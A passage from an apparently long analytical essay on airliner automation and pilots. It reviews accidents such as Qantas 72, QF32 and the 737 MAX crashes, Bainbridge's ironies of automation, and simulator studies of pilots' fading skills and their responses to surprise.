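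The computers had a filter for bad data. When one unit's angle of attack reading jumped away from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the same unit produced another spike just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it as valid data. On Qantas 72 the spikes showed an angle of about 50 degrees, so the envelope protection lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes when it developed the software in the early 1990s, according to the findings listed in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*.

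The captain's pull on the stick may have mattered less than it seemed, because the false command ended by itself. But with the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft could not reach an airport unless someone flew it there or engaged and directed the A330's second autopilot. The crew also had to decide which alarms to believe. They were right to disbelieve a stall warning, though doing so was fatal on Air France 447 eight months later. They judged that the aircraft might pitch down again and that the injured needed help quickly, so they diverted to Learmonth, an airfield in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop.

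Airbus eventually redesigned the filter so that no single unit could corrupt its output. Until then, it relied on A330 crews to make up for the software flaw by switching off any unit that developed this fault. When another Qantas A330 developed it that December, the pilots followed the new procedure and returned to Perth without a pitch-down.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 as it climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) traced the burst to a badly made oil pipe, which cracked and leaked. The oil caught fire, a turbine disc broke apart, and pieces of it tore through the left wing, cutting wires and puncturing fuel tanks.

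The autopilot still worked, and the captain used it to hold height and heading. He expected the autothrottle to reduce power, but it had stopped working, so he pulled the thrust levers back himself. The A380's monitoring system, which lists each failure with the steps for dealing with it, displayed dozens of messages. The crew circled near Singapore and worked through them for about 50 minutes. They skipped several steps that called for moving fuel between tanks because they did not know which parts of the fuel system were intact.

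The aircraft was about 50 tonnes above its maximum landing weight and its brakes were partly disabled. The landing-distance program at first returned no result. The runway was dry, so the pilots removed the entries for a wet runway, and the program then predicted a stop with 100 metres to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach. On the way down the captain left two engines at fixed thrust and controlled speed with the one that still responded normally. The autopilot kept disconnecting, and from about 1,000 feet he flew by hand.

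After landing, one engine would not shut down and fuel was leaking near hot brakes. The crew judged that passengers were safer in their seats than on the evacuation slides, and nobody was hurt.

The monitoring system could list failures and recommend a response to each, but the crew had to work out what the failures meant in combination and whether damage had made a recommended step dangerous. In its preliminary report, the ATSB highlighted how thorough and systematic the crew were, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* (2010). But there were five pilots in the cockpit, including two extra captains there for a routine check. The flight is therefore good evidence for having several experienced people available, but weaker evidence for what an ordinary crew of two would have managed.

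### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust. The captain took over the controls, decided that he could not safely reach a runway, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. Boats picked up all 155 people on board.

No system on the aircraft could choose a river as a landing site. The pilots had time for only about a third of the written procedure, whose designers had assumed a failure at high altitude. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, much earlier than the checklist called for. That kept the electrical supply going and the flight-control computers in normal law, so envelope protection remained available. The NTSB credited this protection with letting him pull the stick fully back just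 above the water without stalling, though it also found that another feature of the software had slightly limited how far the nose rose.

In simulator tests for the investigation, some pilots got back to LaGuardia, but only when they turned immediately. When the investigators added a 35-second delay to recognise the problem and decide what to do, the attempt failed. An automated system that recognised the failure instantly might therefore have reached a runway, but if it had misjudged whether it could, the aircraft might have crashed in a densely populated city.

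### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing counted on

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. This changed the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to satisfy the certification rules. If the angle of attack rose too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Each activation could move the tailplane 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. Pilots could stop it with a thumb switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

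Certification rules are stricter for designs whose failure would do more harm, and they do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the grade that loss of airspeed readings had before the Air France 447 crash. That grade allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counter it by pulling back on the control column and trimming the other way, and switch off the electric trim motor if it continued.

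A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and had described the result as catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tailplane movement alone, although a failed sensor also shook the control column to warn of a stall and triggered messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

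Three crews encountered the fault within five months. On 28 October 2018 the pilots of a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta, with an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and finished the flight by hand. They did not record in the aircraft's log that they had switched it off. The next morning the same aircraft took off as Lion Air 610. Its captain trimmed against MCAS more than twenty times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew could not have known what was moving the tailplane.

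Boeing and the FAA then told crews to use the cut-off switches. An internal FAA analysis that December assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, but still predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. On 10 March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian 302 did switch off the electric trim. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS had started the accident but objected that the final report neglected the crew's handling of thrust and speed.

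Three cases are a tiny sample, but one success in three is far below 99 in 100. The accidents also show a drawback of keeping pilots. A designer who couldn't rely on pilots could not have rated this failure so mildly and would have needed a second sensor. A human fallback can therefore make emergencies more frequent by allowing the manufacturer to build a less reliable machine. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column.

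### The JetBlue upset and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the investigation record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says the pitch-down probably happened as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) took over from another. These computers move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

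In *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25*, issued on 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines that solar flares could disrupt elevator aileron computers (ELACs) running a software version called L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the computers before flying passengers again. The order affected around 6,000 aircraft. The industry news service ch-aviation reported that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most.

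The solar explanation is doubtful. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, pointed out that no burst of solar protons was under way in late October, and that most specialists thought a cosmic ray more likely. Either kind of particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Airliners normally survive this because several channels perform the same calculation and outvote a wrong result. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who has developed safety-critical software for decades, suspects that L104 added a function the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess.

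The NTSB has not announced a final conclusion about the cause, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

The autopilot dealt with the upset on this flight before the crew needed to act. Pilots would also be little help in the worst case Airbus described, because the structure could fail before anyone reacted. The recall is more important for showing that one update had put the same weakness into thousands of aircraft. Pilots can share a weakness too, as the crews who dismissed stall warnings did, but spreading one that widely takes years of common training.

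### Germanwings 9525 and deliberate crashes

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The autopilot flew a steady descent for about ten minutes while the captain tried and failed to break through the door. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the September 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out. The co-pilot did not answer the controllers or react to the terrain alarm. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

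The BEA found that the co-pilot had probably been suffering from a psychotic depressive episode. Several doctors had seen him in the preceding months, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None of them told the airline or the authorities. The co-pilot had strong reasons to hide the illness, since he stood to lose his licence and income. On the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he had briefly set the target altitude to 100 feet.

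Crashes that pilots cause deliberately are rare, and the usual accident statistics omit them. IATA left Germanwings out of its 2015 accident figures because the crash was a deliberate act. Since 1994, official investigations have attributed two other airline crashes to a pilot's deliberate actions: Royal Air Maroc 630 in 1994, which killed 44 people, and LAM Mozambique 470 in 2013, which killed 33. Governments disagree about two more. US investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir 990 to a relief pilot's control inputs, which Egypt disputes. They also believed that a pilot had deliberately crashed SilkAir 185 in 1997, but Indonesia could not determine the cause.

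Airlines made roughly 850 million flights between 1994 and 2025. Pilots deliberately crashed about one in 280 million of them, or one in 170 million if the two disputed cases are included. Adding that rate, about 0.004 to 0.006 per million flights, to IATA's 2025 fatal accident rate would raise it by 2 to 3%. The true number of deliberate crashes could be higher, because a few disappearances and crashes, such as Malaysia Airlines 370 in 2014, remain unexplained.

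After the Germanwings crash, EASA advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, and later let them decide based on a risk assessment. The second person was there to protect the flight from the pilot at the controls, a purpose unrelated to the automation's reliability.

### Air India 171

The crash of Air India 171 on 12 June 2025 is not yet evidence for or against pilots. India's investigators reported in their preliminary findings, summarised in The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), that the cockpit's fuel control switches had moved to cut-off shortly after take-off and that both engines had lost power. The switches then returned to run, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover in time. The investigators did not establish why the switches had moved.

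In July 2026 the Indian government said that examiners had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism and were still studying the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The finding makes one technical explanation less likely, but it does not establish that a pilot moved the switches, let alone what the pilot intended. In November the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost over and the court might have the result in two or three weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court* (2026).

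### Whether better automation would have prevented both

Supporters of further automation argue that better software would not have pitched Qantas 72 down, so its crew would not have had to save it, and that software with more authority would have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot from crashing the plane.

The reply is largely right about faults that begin in the software. Airbus and Boeing both removed the specific flaws that investigators found, but only after those flaws had hurt or killed people. New versions can also bring new faults, as L104 apparently did. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that the FAA has been investigating software in some 737 MAX jets that could make an automated flight guidance system disengage during an aborted landing. Pilots would then have to take over at one of the busiest moments of a flight.

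A burst engine caused the emergency on Qantas 32, and geese caused the one on US Airways 1549. An autopilot that failed a tenth as often would not have prevented either. To replace those crews, engineers would need a system that could fly with much of its wiring cut, work out which of its remaining sensors to trust, and choose somewhere to land. They may manage to build one, but its reliability on ordinary flights, however good, would be weak evidence of how well it could cope with such damage.

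On the Germanwings flight, the autopilot accepted a target of 100 feet above sea level while the aircraft was heading for the Alps. US Air Force F-16s already carry software that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but to stop a determined pilot, such a system would have to ignore the pilot's commands and have no off switch. On the 737 MAX and at Nagoya in 1994, though, the crews needed to overrule or disconnect automation that was moving the tailplane the wrong way. An aircraft cannot give final authority to the software in the first case and to the pilots in the second unless something on board can reliably distinguish between them.

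Deliberate crashes are so rare that this software would have to be very reliable. The ATSB found that Qantas 72 was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which the flaw in the filter shared by the A330 and the closely related A340 led to a pitch-down. If the average flight lasted five hours, that is about one in 5.6 million flights, or 30 to 50 times the estimated rate of deliberate crashes. The two rates are not directly comparable, because nobody died on Qantas 72. But if stopping deliberate crashes were the only benefit, a system that could overrule the pilots would have to cause fewer than one fatal accident in roughly 200 million flights. Such a system would also prevent some accidental collisions with terrain, which are far more common than deliberate crashes. A version that pilots could switch off would still provide most of that benefit, and would let the crew regain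 control if its data were wrong.

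## Theory and simulator experiments on fading skill and attention

Pilots can take over from faulty automation only if they notice the fault and can still fly well enough themselves. Psychologists doubted both long before airliners became as reliable as they are now. Lisanne Bainbridge, then at University College London, made the best-known argument for these doubts, and researchers have since tested parts of it on airline pilots in simulators.

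### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean an outcome opposite to what people expected. Designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

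Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. The fine timing this requires fades without practice, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic system may handle it like a beginner. Veterans also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

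The operator also needs knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need a current picture of what the system is doing, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on much less information. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills.

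Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace the visual watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if designers installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can.

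An aircraft in flight cannot deal with a failure by shutting itself down, as an industrial plant sometimes can. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Thoroughly practised responses could give them time to think. Because simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

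### Later reviews and critics

Barry Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, reviewed the argument in a 2017 paper also called *Ironies of Automation* and concluded that the problems remained unsolved. He traced the argument's background to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators there blamed operator error, and some managers and regulators wanted to remove operators altogether. Strauch sided with Bainbridge against this, arguing that no system can be free of failure. That is true, but removing the operators could still make a system safer if they cause more accidents than they prevent.

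Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, accept Bainbridge's ironies but think she did not explicitly address a more basic mistake. Designers often assume that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. But the person and the machine affect each other's work, so automating one task changes the tasks that remain.

Hollnagel and Dekker also object to treating variation in how people work as a defect. They argue that written procedures never match real conditions exactly, and that people make systems work by adapting. If so, training pilots only to reproduce a standard response could weaken the ability to adapt that makes them useful in an emergency nobody planned for. Hollnagel and Dekker support this view with examples, not measurements, and say little about how often improvisation goes wrong. The crew of Qantas 32 did well to skip some checklist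 steps, but the pilot flying on Air France 447 also departed from procedure, and the aircraft crashed.

### What the argument predicts

In the formula for fatal accidents given earlier, *f* was the number of flights per million that would end fatally unless the crew stepped in, and *s* was the share of those flights that crews save. Bainbridge's argument implies that *s* falls as *f* falls.

Even with such a link, better automation can make flying safer. Suppose *f* falls from 100 to 10 flights per million while *s* falls from 90% to 80%. Crews then fail to save 2 flights per million instead of 10. But if crews start out very good, a smaller decline can cancel the benefit. If *s* falls from 99.9% to 99% during the same tenfold improvement in automation, crews fail to save 0.1 flights per million both before and after.

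The argument also combines two causes that can occur separately. Hand-flying skill fades because the autopilot does the flying, regardless of how often it fails. Airline pilots already fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight, so a more reliable autopilot would hardly reduce their practice further. Greater reliability does take away their experience of failures and any reason to expect one. Further improvements to the automation may therefore harm attention and readiness for surprise more than hand-flying skill.

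If Bainbridge was right, pilots who have flown by hand recently should do better than pilots who have only flown for more years. Skills that the automation has taken over completely should have deteriorated more than skills pilots still use. Pilots' attention should drift more when the automation does more, and they should handle an unexpected emergency worse than a rehearsed one.

### Hand skills and thinking skills

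Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Each flew with the complete autoflight system, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and also by hand on raw data. A 747 pilot working with the experimenters sat in the other seat and carried out routine requests, but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

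Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on to keep in practice, but only two said the same of flying on raw data. Even so, their control of the aircraft held up fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with full automation, 23% with the flight director and 15% on raw data, but these differences could be due to chance.

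Pilots had the clearest trouble hand-flying with partial automation. After abandoning an approach, they missed 38% of their speed targets when they steered by hand with the autothrottle and flight director on, but only 6% on raw data. Casner and colleagues thought this busy phase had overwhelmed some pilots. Because pilots made similar mistakes during the arrival, the researchers also suspected that they did not fully understand how to use the autothrottle without the autopilot. The crew of Asiana 214 had made that kind of mistake.

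Pilots did much worse when they had to do the thinking that the automation normally does. In one part of the test, they navigated without the FMS, using radio beacons called VORs. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

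The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging on the pilot's side | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong on the pilot's side | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
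| Every airspeed display wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed each problem, but many did not work out its cause in time to avoid the consequences. With the false airspeed, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen then lowered the nose, unlike the pilot flying on Air France 447. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, but the others set it off 4 to 13 times. Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggested that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

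Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that showed the same contrast between hand and thinking skills. Pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, but they became significantly worse at recalling procedures and tracking the aircraft's position.

The 2014 experiment shows that some of the 747 pilots' skills were poor, but not that they had declined, because nobody had tested the pilots earlier in their careers. Forgetting is the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 pilots recalled considerable training with VORs and none now practised with them. Forgetting is a less certain explanation for the trouble with instrument faults, which might have confused the same pilots twenty years earlier.

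### Recent practice against long experience

Long-haul captains are a useful test case because they have a lot of experience but little recent practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 of them with 30 short-haul first officers from the same European airline. On average, the captains had about 15,000 flight hours but had made only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, while the first officers had about 3,400 hours and had made 16.6 landings. The airline scheduled nearly all of the pilots for the test as part of their normal duties, which reduced the risk that only confident pilots would take part.

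The session took place at night and resembled the end of a long flight. After one abandoned approach, the experimenters disabled the autopilot and flight director, so the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway using raw data. Licensing rules allowed them to stray by one dot on the display in either direction. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded that limit. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The continuous recordings are stronger evidence of a difference, because the captains' typical error was more than twice that of the first officers, both sideways and vertically.

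The captains were also twenty years older than the first officers and flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Age, rank or the aircraft could therefore explain part of the gap. Haslbeck and Hörmann addressed some of this in *Flying the Needles* (2016), which reports on 126 randomly selected short- and long-haul pilots, with captains and first officers in each group. Whether a pilot flew short- or long-haul predicted accuracy on a raw-data approach better than anything else. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

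Ebbatson had already reached a similar result from a large set of manual flying data. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, he found that flying in the few weeks before a test mattered more than total career hours, and he expected an even stronger effect among long-haul pilots. The later experiments matched his expectation, which makes the finding more credible. The cause is still somewhat uncertain, because long-haul pilots also fly different aircraft and have different working patterns from short-haul pilots.

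These comparisons concern practice, and a pilot could lack practice for reasons other than automation. The most direct evidence on automation comes from a 1995 experiment by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues also describe. Pilots accustomed to automated cockpits strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path than pilots who were not.

### Studies that seem to disagree

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports an experiment by an Airbus captain on 30 pilots at US airlines during their regular simulator training. Without a briefing, the pilots flew a take-off, an engine failure at take-off, a holding pattern, an approach and an abandoned approach, all on raw data and without the autothrottle. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Every average was below that standard, from under 2.4 for the holding pattern to 3.2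 for the take-off. The 12 pilots of larger, wide-body aircraft and the 18 pilots of narrow-body aircraft got similar grades, although the narrow-body pilots make many more take-offs and landings.

Gillen thinks two effects cancelled out, because wide-body pilots had spent more time on older aircraft while narrow-body pilots had more recent practice. That is possible, but the tasks and the grading may be enough to explain the result. Frequent landings give short-haul pilots more practice in following the beams to a runway, which is what the German experiments measured. But landings give hardly any practice in flying a holding pattern on raw data, which neither group does on ordinary flights. Whole-number grades from an examiner would also miss differences that a simulator's recordings can detect.

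Differences in measurement also largely explain why Casner and colleagues found hand skills mostly intact while Haslbeck and Hörmann found them eroded. On the approach, Casner's team counted an error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's team used the licensing limit of one dot, which is typically half that deviation. A pilot who strayed by a dot and a half would therefore typically fail only the Haslbeck team's measure. Most pilots in these experiments could keep an aircraft that was working normally roughly where it should be, but many could not do so with the precision their licences require.

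Gillen's pilots did not realise how much their skills had faded. All 30 agreed at least somewhat that they could fly the test manoeuvres on raw data. Four-fifths strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but they may have done so with the flight director on. Casner and colleagues concluded that such practice is probably not enough to maintain the skill of scanning raw instruments.

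### Pilots back after one or two years

In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, an FAA-sponsored study by the aerospace company Honeywell, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) compared eight current pilots with eight who had not flown airliners for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown them for 12 to 24 months. Half of each group flew an Airbus A320 simulator and half a Boeing 737 simulator on a trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. After each of the trip's seven parts, the researchers asked the pilots what they had been thinking and doing.

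Knowledge of the automation seemed to fade most. Pilots who had been away for more than a year were more likely to select the wrong autoflight mode, sometimes forgot how to get the mode they wanted, and struggled to find pages in the FMS. They also took longer to gather information and make estimates. They still knew the principles of flight, the standard way to fly each phase and the local features of the airports. All 24 pilots flew a stable final approach, though some who had been away set the flaps and landing gear later than usual, and two of those forgot to call for the landing checklist.

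Skill in operating automation therefore also fades without practice. A pilot who practised only raw-data flying might lose the ability to use the autoflight system well, and training time spent on one skill is not available for the other.

Decay explains other results less well. When a controller told the pilots to hold, 12 of the 24 entered the holding pattern incorrectly. Three were in the current group, six in the group away for 6 to 12 months and three in the group away longest. Time away does not explain this error, because current pilots also made it. The pilots had all looked at the pattern on the map display and seemed satisfied, and three discovered their mistake only while explaining afterwards how they had checked it.

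Eleven of the 16 pilots who had been away returned five months later. Four of the six who had got the hold wrong now got it right, presumably because they remembered the exercise. In another task, five pilots agreed to a controller's request to reach a certain height by a deadline, but three of them miscalculated the required rate of climb. The calculation was somewhat harder than on their first visit. The study had four pilots from each group on each aircraft, and its tasks changed or became familiar, so it is more useful for suggesting which skills to watch than for measuring how fast they decline.

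### Attention while the automation flies

About every two minutes, Casner's team asked the 747 pilots whether they were thinking about the task in hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with full automation, 11.7% when hand-flying with the flight director and 6.9% on raw data. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of a companion study from the same sessions, the automation should have given pilots more time to think ahead, but their minds sometimes wandered instead in uneventful periods.

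Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed displays were wrong (0.76), but they did not fly less accurately by hand. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following what the FMS is doing lose the ability to do its work. The same correlations would appear, however, if weaker navigators found the task less absorbing. The estimates are also imprecise, because with 16 pilots a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

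Bainbridge's claim that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults seems too strong for a cockpit, where pilots talk to controllers, check fuel and weather, and have alarms to alert them to many faults. Even with full automation, the 747 pilots were thinking about the flight four-fifths of the time. But being asked a question every two minutes probably helped keep them alert, and an arrival at an unfamiliar airport is much busier than the middle of an ocean crossing.

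Experiments outside the cockpit have tested more directly whether greater automation makes it harder for people to take over. An analysis combining many of them found that as automation did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

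*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 university students directed simulated air traffic. For half the students, the software highlighted conflicts, meaning aircraft that might come too close to each other, and left the decision to the student. For the other half, it separated the aircraft itself. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts without warning. Students whose software separated the aircraft took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts than students whose software only highlighted them, but resolved about as many.

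Twelve seconds would matter greatly in some emergencies, such as an unwanted MCAS activation on the 737 MAX. But students with an hour or two of training are poor substitutes for airline pilots, and no airliner's autopilot fails at a fifth of its tasks. The failures in the experiment were also silent, as on Asiana 214 but not on Air France 447.

Across both versions of the software, students in the 2025 experiment were more likely to catch a conflict it had missed when their trust was above their own average. This casts doubt on the idea that people become complacent and stop checking a reliable machine because they trust it too much. An earlier study by the same group had found that students became slower to step in when their trust rose, but the 2025 experiment did not reproduce this. Students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they felt busier or more tired than usual. Overload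 was therefore a clearer danger than idleness, at least over half-hour sessions.

Automation can also help people think in an emergency. Bainbridge cited a 1981 study in which pilots with an autopilot planned less thoroughly when the problem was in the environment, which the autopilot was handling, but more thoroughly when the problem was with the aircraft, because the autopilot had freed them from steering. The captain of Qantas 32 used his autopilot in the same way. A failure that leaves the autopilot working is therefore easier to manage than one that also disables it, even for a pilot with excellent hand-flying skills.

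### Rehearsed and unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. In a 2013 experiment by Casner and colleagues, 18 pilots faced a stall, a sudden wind change near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, the pilots responded more slowly and followed the procedures less correctly when the events surprised them.

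Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, had 20 airline pilots practise in predictable exercises and then recover from a stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the FAA's recommended recovery steps when surprised. Because the experiment compared the same pilots in both conditions, differences in skill between pilots cannot explain the result. It is therefore stronger evidence about surprise than the comparisons between fleets are about practice.

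The result also bears on Bainbridge's final irony. If more training meant only repeating the same announced stall, pilots could become very good at the exercise and still struggle with an unexpected one in flight. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that a further study had compared predictable training with varied, unpredictable training, and that the results for the varied kind were very promising. She attributed this to pilots building a better understanding of what is happening when they have to work it out themselves. This is close to Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, and regulators have since added surprise to their training rules.

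A newer experiment complicates the explanation. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of startle, the initial jolt, from those of surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight short scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Some scenarios included a lightning strike, a blank main display, a false stall warning or cargo that broke loose. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Pilots who reported more startle took longer to respond, but surprise had no significant association with response speed.

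That seems to conflict with the view that lasting surprise, more than the initial jolt, explains what happened on Air France 447. But the experiment is not conclusive, because it measured the clicking task for only the first 28 seconds after each event. Several events also needed no action, so a pilot could be surprised without having a hard problem to solve. The earlier stall experiment measured how well pilots carried out a recovery, which is closer to what matters in an accident. The two results are compatible if a jolt briefly slows all thinking, while surprise harms performance when a pilot has to find the right explanation before choosing what to do.

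### Limits of simulator evidence

Pilots in simulator experiments expect something to happen. Chen and colleagues defined startle and surprise for their pilots at the briefing, and built in extra surprising scenarios because they expected pilots to be hard to surprise. An airline crew may fly for years without a serious failure, so pilots are probably less prepared for real emergencies than for these experiments. The measured effects of surprise are therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

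Simulators also lack the danger of a real emergency, in which fear may make pilots perform worse, though some may try harder than they would in a test. Using volunteers adds another bias if pilots who doubt their skills don't sign up, so Haslbeck and colleagues had the airline choose the participants.

Other features of these experiments make pilots look worse than they would on a real flight. The second pilot in the 747 experiment deliberately kept quiet, and pilots who later noticed they had entered the wrong holding pattern said they would have expected a colleague to catch the mistake. Testing pilots one at a time leaves out much of what a crew is for, although a second pilot will not catch every error, as Air France 447 showed. Casner's team also disabled the normal fault warnings, which made the task harder than most real failures.

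Most importantly, none of these experiments measured the share of otherwise fatal flights that crews save. A pilot who strays more than one dot from the beam fails a licensing standard but would usually still land safely. Samples of this size also could not detect the small changes that matter most. If crews went from losing one in 1,000 of the flights that depended on them to losing one in 100, that would cancel the benefit of a tenfold improvement in the automation. Yet even at the higher loss rate, a test of 126 crews, each facing one such emergency, would have a 28% chance of recording no losses.

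## What observers and flight data show about ordinary flights

Accident files don't include flights on which something went wrong but the crew dealt with it. Counting those requires observing flights chosen before anyone knows how they will end. Airlines do this with the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record problems and how the pilots handle them.

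### How LOSA works

The observers work for the airline and ride on a sample of its flights over a set period. They record threats, errors and undesired aircraft states. A threat is anything that complicates the flight and could reduce its safety margin, such as a storm or a broken instrument. An error is a mistake by the crew. An undesired aircraft state is a situation the aircraft should not be in, such as flying too fast or off its route.

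For example, a controller may change the runway late in the descent, which is a threat. A pilot may then select the wrong approach in the FMS, which is an error. Unless the other pilot notices, the aircraft may turn the wrong way, which is an undesired state. The observers also rate the crew, write accounts of what they saw and, if there is time, ask the pilots what confuses them about the aircraft.

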